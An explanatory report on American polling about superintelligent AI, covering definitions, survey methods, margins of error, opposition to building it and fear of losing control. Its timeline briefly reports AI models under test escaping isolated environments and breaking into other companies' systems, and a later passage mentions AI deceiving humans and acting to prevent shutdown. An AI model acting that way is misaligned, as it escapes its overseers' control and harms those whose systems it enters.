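# American public opinion on superintelligent AI: opposition to building it, fear of losing control, and fear of losing jobs

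## What the polls ask and how to read their numbers

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since 2023, and far more often since autumn 2025, pollsters have asked Americans whether anyone should build it, whether people could keep control of it, and what AI will do to jobs. They typically survey 1,000 to 3,500 people per poll, online or by phone, and report the answers as percentages of the country.

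The published figures differ widely, both because opinion has changed over the period and because pollsters have asked different samples about different things, in different words. Readers need some vocabulary and one formula to compare the percentages.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, uses the word for AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In a September 2026 bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also apply it to any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A system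 could meet this second criterion and still be worse than people at many tasks.

The word became even less clear that same month, when President Trump announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Anyone who had followed that news could think a later poll question about superintelligence meant AI of any kind, unless the pollster defined the term.

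Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways humans cannot stop or correct. Misuse means people doing harm with AI they control, such as a fraudster using a chatbot. Respondents distinguish between the two when asked to choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A question about "AI harming people" that leaves out this distinction measures both fears together.

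Job-loss concern is worry that AI will eliminate work. It also comes in two versions, one about society and one about the respondent's own household, and the two can get opposite answers. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs overall, while 69% of those with a job were not especially worried about losing their own, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. The 70% figure measures expectation rather than worry, since someone can expect fewer jobs and not mind, or think the loss unlikely and still worry about it.

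### Attitude, concern and salience

Some poll questions measure attitudes, such as whether companies should build superintelligence or whether the government should regulate it, while others measure how worried people are. Quinnipiac University Poll asked both kinds in its September survey. It found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 73% includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, two groups that headlines tend to merge.

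Neither figure reveals how often people think about AI, or whether it would change their vote. That is salience: how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against other issues. A survey from April 2023, which AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists in a catalogue that its editors kept up until January 2024, has an unusually clear example of the gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against, after respondents had read messages on each side. In the same survey 71% said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or "not at all". People can hold a view on AI, and give it sincerely when asked, without the subject taking up much of their attention. (The survey is old, and daily worry is only a rough stand-in for salience, since it involves no comparison with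 inflation or health care.)

The format of a question also matters. In a rating question, respondents judge each item separately, so many items can score high at once. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 used this format. The share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a ranking or forced-choice question, such as Quinnipiac's on misuse and autonomous agents, respondents must put one item above another, so a worry can come second even if nearly everyone shares it.

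### Who answers

A poll of adults covers everyone aged 18 or over, including people who will never vote. Registered voters are a narrower group, and likely voters are narrower still. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, its interviewers speak to all adults, take their word on whether they are registered, and identify likely voters with screening questions on matters such as past voting and interest in politics. For Fox News' December 2025 survey on AI, the pollsters instead drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached them by landline, mobile or text message, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Most of the national AI polls of September and October 2026 are polls of adults, so they describe the public better than they describe the electorate.

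A bigger difference between polls is how they recruit respondents. To build a probability panel, pollsters choose home addresses or phone numbers at random and invite the people they reach to join. Opt-in panels consist of volunteers who come through advertisements or reward sites, or sign up on their own. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each kind with official figures on 28 subjects, from voting to health. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, but came close on how people had voted in 2020.

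It is hard to say how far this carries over to AI, because there is no official count of Americans who oppose superintelligence. David Dutwin runs a probability panel at the research organisation NORC and so competes with the opt-in firms, but he concedes that their national estimates often align closely with benchmarks. Dutwin (2025) writes that their estimates for demographic subgroups are less stable.

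Part of the problem is that some people click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested for them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 people taken in November 2024. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such checks. Seven percent answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In an earlier study, Pew had found that pattern in only 1% to 2% of probability-panel respondents. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of what it says.

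Respondents who agree with everything inflate small percentages the most. Suppose they make up 7% of a sample. If 60% of the genuine respondents agree with a statement, the poll will show about 63%. If only 5% of them agree, the poll will show about 12%, more than double the true figure. Majority findings about AI can therefore hold even with a fair number of bogus answers, but small shares holding an extreme view may be largely an artefact. Mercer found that insincere respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, so an opt-in poll's figure for young adults is among its least reliable.

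Almost every pollster then weights the answers. If people under 30 make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, each of their answers counts double. Quinnipiac weights by gender, age, education, race and region to match Census figures, and sometimes by party and past vote. Weighting corrects an imbalance only in the traits the pollster weights on. If people uneasy about technology avoid online surveys, whatever their age or education, weighting to Census figures won't correct for their absence.

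### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ somewhat from the population by chance. The margin of error describes how much. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. The 1.96 is there because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

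If 58% of 1,000 people polled give the same answer, the margin of error is calculated from p(1−p), which is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0156, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0306, or about ±3.1 points. The true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%, though roughly one time in twenty it will lie outside that range. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the same range for its own example of 58% with a margin of 3.

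The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so increasing a sample from 1,000 people to 2,000 lowers the margin by only about one point. Subgroups have much wider margins, such as 6.9 points for a group of 200 within a poll of 1,000.

Comparing two polls means combining their margins of error, which news reports often fail to do. Reuters/Ipsos found in September 2026 that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is close to 4 points even under ideal random sampling, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin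 of error* recommends looking for a pattern across many polls, which seems right for AI polling too.

The formula leaves out a lot, including the effect of weighting, which makes results more variable. Careful pollsters enlarge the margin to allow for this. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a margin of 3.3 points for Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, while the formula alone gives 2.6. With a margin of 3.3 points, the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 adults.

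No adjustment of this sort captures the effect of wording or of who agrees to answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) shows how high nonresponse can be in one of the better surveys. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members Pew approached took part, a response rate of 86%. The rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had later dropped out. The stated margin of ±1.8 points does not measure how the other 97% might differ from those who answered.

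Election polls give some idea of the total error because they can be checked against the vote. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, which put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, about twice what pollsters usually state. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). Polls about superintelligence can't be checked against a vote, so it seems prudent to treat two AI polls that differ by a few points as agreeing.

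The margin of error does not strictly apply to opt-in polls, because nobody knows what chance each person had of being in the sample. AAPOR notes that some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead. It looks like a margin of error but depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Who runs the polls

Independent survey bodies and universities, such as Pew, Gallup, NORC and Quinnipiac University, which pays for all its own polls, have no declared stake in AI policy. They often repeat a question in the same words, which makes their trends the most useful.

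News organisations usually hire a polling firm or work with a survey body. The Associated Press works with NORC, Reuters with Ipsos, and Fox News with a Democratic and a Republican firm. Their methods vary. Before the 2020 election, Pew Research Center noted that CBS News and Politico used opt-in panels while the Associated Press used a panel recruited offline. News polls also tend to ask about topics in the headlines, so they are timely, but respondents have often just heard alarming news.

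Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, commission polls to support a case. Their samples may be as good as anyone's, since YouGov has run surveys for both the AI Policy Institute and *The Economist*. Sponsors exert influence by choosing the questions, any arguments that respondents read first, and whether to publish. In its entries for Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, AI Impacts warns that publication may depend on the results.

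AI companies can also commission polls, and they have a commercial interest in the answers. Their interests differ, though, because some of their leaders have called for slower development. Readers can check a poll from any sponsor against its topline, the published table that gives the exact wording of each question and the overall percentages.

### What happened when

Many of the polls came within days of a major event, and some of those events were about the subject of the poll.

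- **October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It releases a poll of its own alongside, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute.
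- **Late July 2026.** OpenAI discloses that models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclose break-ins by their models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.
- **12 September 2026.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing AI development.
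- **23 September 2026.** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill to ban superintelligence.
- **29 September 2026.** Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves.
- **3 November 2026.** Midterm elections for Congress.

Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) dates the start of Politico's interviews to 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which finished on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The timing of the bill is less clear. MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, and Blaze Media was already discussing it on the 17th, so respondents in the mid-September polls may have heard of the proposal before its formal unveiling.

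## Opposition to building superintelligence

People who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence can mean different things. Some think nobody should ever build it. Others oppose it conditionally and would allow it once someone has shown that it is safe and that humans can control it. Still others just want AI development to slow down, and may be happy with superintelligence eventually.

Journalists and campaigners often conflate support for a conditional ban on superintelligence with support for a permanent one. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition and sets conditions for lifting it. Transformer reported it under a headline about a "superintelligence ban", with a line beneath about the 30% of Americans who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which is a stronger view than the one the signatories endorsed.

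The difference between conditional and absolute opposition would matter most if an AI company produced convincing evidence that its system was safe. That evidence would satisfy people who oppose superintelligence only until it is shown to be safe, but it would give people who said "never" no reason to change their minds.

### Polls from 2023

Pollsters asked about the speed of AI development before they asked about superintelligence. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, then a new think tank. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. The question covered AI in general, so respondents could have favored a slowdown because of deepfakes or AI-written school essays, without considering superintelligence.

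The choice between slowing down and speeding up probably enlarged that majority. People who are content with the current pace have no obvious answer, and some of them may settle for slowing down. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% said the pace of AI development was too fast, 30% said it was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow.

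The AI Policy Institute polled 1,118 people about superintelligence in early September 2023, again through YouGov. Vox, which defines superintelligent AI as a system smarter than humans, reported that 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. It also quotes a question about delaying superintelligence, which is easier to agree to than preventing it.

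Respondents could only agree, disagree or answer "don't know", so those who would accept superintelligence after thorough testing had no way to say so. Most of them probably agreed, even though "actively prevent" sounds like "never". Respondents who agree with everything may have added a few points to the 63%, but probably not enough to account for the majority.

A common argument for building superintelligence is that China will do it if American companies don't. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about versions of this argument in five questions, and a majority rejected it each time. In one, 67% said the country should restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. This is some evidence that opposition persists when people hear a counter-argument, but the institute favours caution, and it chose the counter-argument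 and wrote the questions.

The Sentience Institute got almost the same result for a ban. In its 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Another pair of AIMS questions suggests that these figures are a little high. When the institute asked about support for government regulation that slows AI development, 71% were in favour, but when it asked about opposition, 37% were opposed. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least eight points must come from the wording. If the cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, it presumably raised support for the bans too.

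### What the 64% is made of

The most detailed survey on whether to build superintelligence came two years later. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute published the results. The institute believed this was the first large public survey specifically about attitudes to developing such systems. (That is a little generous, given the 2023 questions.)

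Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) briefly describes how respondents were recruited from a panel and by text message, answered online, and were all "randomly selected". If the panel consisted of volunteers, a random selection from it would still be a sample of volunteers. The stated margin of error of ±2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,000 people with evenly split opinion, so it does not account for weighting.

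The survey covered expert-level AI and superhuman AI, its term for superintelligence. It defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read examples, including making scientific discoveries beyond human reach, outmanoeuvring human organisations, and designing even better AI. The description ended with a statement that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

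Bryson Gillette then classed people as "not bought in" if they wanted no development ever, or none until someone had confirmed that the technology could be controlled and made safe. It classed them as "bought in" if they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Those who gave any other view were "ambiguous".

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports some of the shares within each camp, and subtraction gives the rest.

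| View on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

The widely quoted 64% is the sum of the 30% who said "never" and the 34% who set a condition. It would be wrong to report it as 64% support for a permanent ban, and also wrong to say that 64% would accept superintelligence once it was safe. (The same survey produced a second 64%, for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That came from a separate question.)

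Moving from expert-level to superhuman AI adds only 7 points to the total who don't currently support building it, but the share saying "never" nearly doubles, and the share who would accept it with proof of safety falls. Some people who would accept expert-level AI if it were proven safe apparently think no proof would be enough for superhuman AI.

Respondents who set a condition may have meant it, rather than using it as a polite way to refuse. Majorities saw benefits in superhuman AI: 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Someone who wants those things but also fears the technology has a reason to answer "not until it's safe".

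It is less clear what would satisfy them. One person might want a year of government testing, while another might want a mathematical proof that nobody knows how to produce, which in practice is close to "never". When the survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents put international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies developing it, so a company's own assurance would probably do little to satisfy them.

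In a later poll, a ban lost most of its support when the alternative was mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

On each of three questions that offered no conditional answer, two from 2023 and one from 2026, 63% of respondents favored banning or preventing the technology. Bryson Gillette gets almost the same figure, 64%, by adding conditional opponents to absolute ones. When people can choose a condition or a set of standards instead, 21% to 30% still want an outright ban. The match between 63% and 64% may be partly luck, because the samples differ and the questions do not all concern the same technology. But it is what one would expect if most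 conditional opponents choose a ban when there is no middle option.

Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters backed a bill combining a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Because the question covered both measures, its result can't separate voters who supported both from any who supported only one.

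People who want development to go more slowly overlap with both kinds of opponent. In the 2025 survey, 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause in a separate question, so at least 37% supported both. Because these are different policies, many respondents were presumably expressing a general wish for caution and approving whatever seemed to provide it.

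### The 95% claim

Campaigners have also drawn a much larger figure from the 2025 survey, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This appears to count everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", an answer the Future of Life Institute describes as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

The problem with the 95% figure is that it includes the 11% who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business processes. Companies normally compete to release products first, so these people may not object to a race. Arguably they, rather than the 5%, endorsed the status quo. The 95% also includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette itself calls ambiguous and the remaining 4%. Without these three groups, the figure is 64% again.

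The claim is true on a narrower reading, where "a race" means building as fast as possible, because 95% of respondents did not pick that option. But respondents could prefer another option without rejecting this one.

Respondents to the same survey also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, including unrestricted development. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people working in AI or machine learning, at 52%, but it also reached 39% among adults who did badly on a test of what AI can do. That low-scoring group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone amount to about 6% of all adults, which is already more than the 5%. The question was about advanced AI in general, and support might be lower for superhuman AI specifically. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with near-unanimous opposition to a race.

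According to the survey, only about one in twenty Americans would choose the fastest possible development of superhuman AI. This figure alone doesn't show what the rest would prefer.

### Who is opposed

Bryson Gillette describes the make-up of each camp, such as the share of opponents who are women. Readers usually want the reverse, the share of women who are opposed, and it takes a short calculation to get there:

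share of women opposed = (share of opponents who are women × share of adults opposed) / share of adults who are women

In the 2025 survey, about 69% of women and 59% of men were not bought in to superhuman AI. About 22% of men were bought in, roughly twice the share of women (11%). These percentages are estimated from rounded figures. Overall, 64% of respondents were not bought in, 55% of that group were women, and women are about 51% of American adults, so the estimate for women is 0.55 × 0.64 / 0.51. The estimates could easily be off by a point or two, but the gap between the sexes is much larger than that.

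Age seems to matter more. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of opponents. If they are about 38% of all adults, roughly three-quarters of them were opposed, compared with 57% of younger adults. The small group of supporters skewed young and male, with 39% under 35 and 66% men.

Opposition varies less by party. Bryson Gillette describes the opponents as ideologically comparable to adults overall. Neither party is the pro-superintelligence party, though the answers of non-opponents differ somewhat by party. Republicans made up 47% of supporters, and Democrats made up 44% of the ambiguous group.

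The link between knowledge of AI and views on superhuman AI depended on how knowledge was measured. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But when respondents rated their own knowledge, supporters were unusually likely to call themselves advanced or expert, and opponents were unusually likely to say they knew little or only the basics.

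One explanation is that the self-described experts were overconfident. Another is that the test partly measured worry. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent people from shutting it down. Someone who follows news about AI's dangers would get those questions right, but so would someone who assumes the worst about AI, which would help explain why high scorers were more opposed. Both explanations could be true, and either way the result is weak evidence that teaching people about AI would make them more opposed to superintelligence.

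### The 2026 poll

Bryson Gillette conducted another poll, of 1,000 registered voters, at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

It is tempting to set the 58% beside the 64% of a year earlier and conclude that opposition has fallen. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. For two independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is

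1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

With p₁ = 0.64, n₁ = 2,000, p₂ = 0.58 and n₂ = 1,000, the two terms under the square root are 0.000115 and 0.000244. Their sum is 0.000359, and its square root is 0.0189. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.037, or ±3.7 points, which is smaller than the observed difference of 6 points. Weighting would widen the margin, but even if it did so by as much as in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the margin would be only about 4.7 points.

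So the two surveys did get different answers. This does not mean that opinion changed, because the firm asked different people a different question.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,000 adults | 1,000 registered voters |
| Term | Superhuman AI | Superintelligent AI |
| Definition | Significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks | Smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion |
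| Subject of the question | How the technology should be developed, if at all | Companies building it |
| Result | 30% never, 34% only once safe and controllable | 58% opposed |

The definitions are fairly close, although the 2025 one sets a higher bar by comparing AI with the best humans. The results are harder to compare. Bryson Gillette added two answers together to get the 64%, while the 58% is a single answer. Someone who would accept superintelligence once it was proved safe counts toward the 64%. When asked about companies building it, the same person might say they are opposed because nobody has proved it safe yet, or not opposed because they don't object in principle.

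With no change in opinion between the surveys, opposition in 2026 would be 64% if every conditional opponent from 2025 counted as opposed, and 30% if none did. Reaching 58% would take 28 of the 34 points of conditional opponents, or about 82% of them. That share is plausible, so the 2026 result is compatible with no change. It is also compatible with a rise in opposition, if fewer of the conditional opponents would have said they were opposed.

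Other differences between the surveys affect the comparison in different directions, and their combined effect is unknown. Naming companies as the builders could raise opposition, because a respondent may distrust technology companies but accept superintelligence from a public research project. Registered voters are older on average than adults as a whole, and older people were more opposed in 2025, so surveying registered voters should also have raised the 2026 figure. The firm's longer description in 2025, which mentioned extreme risks, might have raised that year's figure.

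The questions on control have the same problem. In 2025, respondents judged whether AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, but in 2026 they estimated how much control humans would keep. A person can think loss of control would be an excellent reason to stop and also think it unlikely. To measure a trend, Bryson Gillette would need to repeat one of its questions word for word with the same kind of sample.

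### Whether people expect it to arrive

People can oppose superintelligence and still expect it to be built. In the 2025 survey, 67% of adults thought that superhuman AI would be developed, 23% thought that something would prevent it, and 11% were not sure. The 23% includes both people who expect the technology to fall short and people who expect the government to step in, so the share who expect regulation to prevent it is smaller.

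The groups differ less on this than on whether anyone should build it:

| Group | Expect development | Expect prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 65% | 27% |
| Independents | 71% | 18% |
| Republicans | 67% | 22% |
| Men | 68% | 24% |
| Women | 66% | 21% |
| Aged 18–54 | 64% | 28% |
| Aged 55 and over | 70% | 14% |

Older adults are the most opposed of these groups and the least likely to think that anything will stop superhuman AI. Across the whole sample, 64% oppose developing it, some of them only until the safety condition is met, and 67% expect it to be developed, so at least 31% must hold both views. Some of these people may expect developers to meet the safety condition first, but many probably don't, because the most common prediction was development with minimal safeguards.

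The Future of Life Institute found that 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, and the same share expected expert-level AI within two. Similarly, the median guess for artificial superintelligence in the 2023 AIMS survey was five years. The Sentience Institute deliberately left the term undefined in its survey, so respondents may have imagined anything from a better chatbot to a machine that could run the world.

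Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI may have led respondents to give earlier dates in 2025, because it included the claim that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Most respondents don't seem to have accepted this claim, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. This suggests that they weren't simply repeating what they had just read, which is mildly reassuring about the rest of the survey.

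## Fear of losing control of AI

In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll, 61% of registered voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. It is tempting to read that as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI, but polls and news reports put at least four different fears under "control":

- AI acting on its own against people, for example by pursuing an aim nobody gave it
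- people using AI to harm others (misuse)
- AI causing human extinction
- individuals losing control over their own lives and choices, for example by depending on AI to make decisions

These fears overlap because extinction could have several causes. A terrorist, for example, could conceivably wipe out humanity by misusing a chatbot that did exactly what he asked and helped him design a virus. So people who worry about extinction aren't necessarily worried about losing control of AI.

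Most of the evidence comes from three national polls of adults in September 2026. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 people online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). YouGov interviewed 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with a margin of error of ±2.5 points. Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September. Alarming news about AI was common that month, including a Straits Times report that an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity.

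The table sorts the main questions by the fear they come closest to measuring.

| Fear | Subject of the question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Autonomous AI agents harming humanity, against humans using AI to do so | Quinnipiac University Poll | 33% more concerned about agents |
| AI acting on its own | AI models acting on their own to harm people | CBS News/YouGov | Most worry |
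| AI acting on its own | How much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette | 61% little or none |
| Misuse | Humans using AI to harm humanity, against autonomous agents | Quinnipiac University Poll | 52% more concerned about humans |
| Misuse | People using AI models to harm others | CBS News/YouGov | A larger majority worry |
| Extinction | Future AI threatening human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
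| Extinction | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico/Public First | 63% moderate or higher |
| Personal control | People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 62% high risk |

None of these questions fully measures loss of control. An AI can do harm on its own while people are still able to shut it off. For example, an agent might delete a company's files unprompted before an engineer switches it off a minute later. Bryson Gillette did ask about control, but people can lose control of a system without it doing any harm.

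### Rogue agents and human misuse

Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but this doesn't necessarily show widespread fear of rogue machines. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33% about autonomous agents.

At least 25% of adults must have been concerned about survival and also chosen humans, since the 73% who were concerned and the 52% who chose humans add up to 125%. Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was also concerned about survival, another 40% of adults were concerned but did not choose agents.

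Respondents could consistently say they were "very concerned" and then choose humans, because the survival question doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity. Someone who fears AI-designed weapons, for example, has good reason to give both answers. Others may fear both rogue agents and malicious people, but fear the people more. The 33% counts only those who fear autonomous AI more than they fear other people using AI.

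The CBS News poll supports this reading because respondents could report each worry without having to choose between them. Most adults worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. As in the other poll, even more worried that people would use models to harm others.

The 73% on the survival question also includes respondents who were only "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The share who were very concerned was 38%, close to the 33% who chose agents, though these may not be the same people.

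Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself. This goes a little beyond the evidence. The question made respondents choose between the two, so it measured how many people worry more about misuse, but not how much more they worry about it.

It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind when they chose "humans". Some probably thought of criminals or hostile governments. Others may have thought of the AI companies, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in their leaders. In May, large majorities told YouGov that AI companies encourage people to use AI partly so that the companies can gain more power, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). A respondent who mainly fears that a reckless company will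 release a system nobody can control could reasonably choose either answer. That may be one reason 12% had no opinion on the forced choice, compared with about 2% on the survival question.

Some pollsters combine rogue AI and misuse in a single question. The Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) shows 63% saying yes, 17% no and 20% unsure. Building a weapon with AI is misuse, but either a criminal using a chatbot or the chatbot itself could blackmail someone. The result therefore doesn't distinguish fear of rogue AI from fear of misuse.

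News outlets have also blurred the difference between worrying about harm and expecting it. The CBS News article says that most Americans worry about models acting on their own, but the title of Salvanto's video report for the network, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans*, describes this worry as an expectation.

### Whether humans would keep control

Bryson Gillette's 61% figure measures what voters expect would happen if someone built superintelligent AI. A person who thinks nobody will ever build it can answer "none" without being worried. The margin of error is about ±3 points, so a clear majority of registered voters probably shared this expectation.

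The survey's definition of superintelligent AI, which Mousicos reports, may have encouraged fear of losing control by mentioning strategy and persuasion, the skills a system would need to outwit the people in charge of it. A definition focused on medicine and engineering might have produced a lower figure, although any accurate account of superintelligence raises the problem of control in some form.

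"Little or no control" also combines two different predictions. People with little control over a system, unlike people with none, might still be able to shut it down in an emergency.

Polls on whether humans *should* keep control get higher figures. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and in an October poll about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Both figures measure support for keeping control, which people can want without fearing that control will fail.

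Many respondents may have answered such questions without knowing how current systems behave. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer could accurately assess its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Public knowledge may have improved since then, given the coverage of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems in July 2026.

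### Extinction and "moderate risk"

Politico asked poll respondents how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave some other answer or had no opinion.

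Politico added the top three answers together and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams quoted in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the people who chose "moderate risk", the figure would be 37%.

There is a reasonable case for including respondents who answered "moderate". They presumably think AI could destroy humanity, and a moderate risk of extinction would be enormous compared with ordinary risks. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has warned of a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade, The Straits Times reported. A respondent who agreed with him might well have chosen "moderate".

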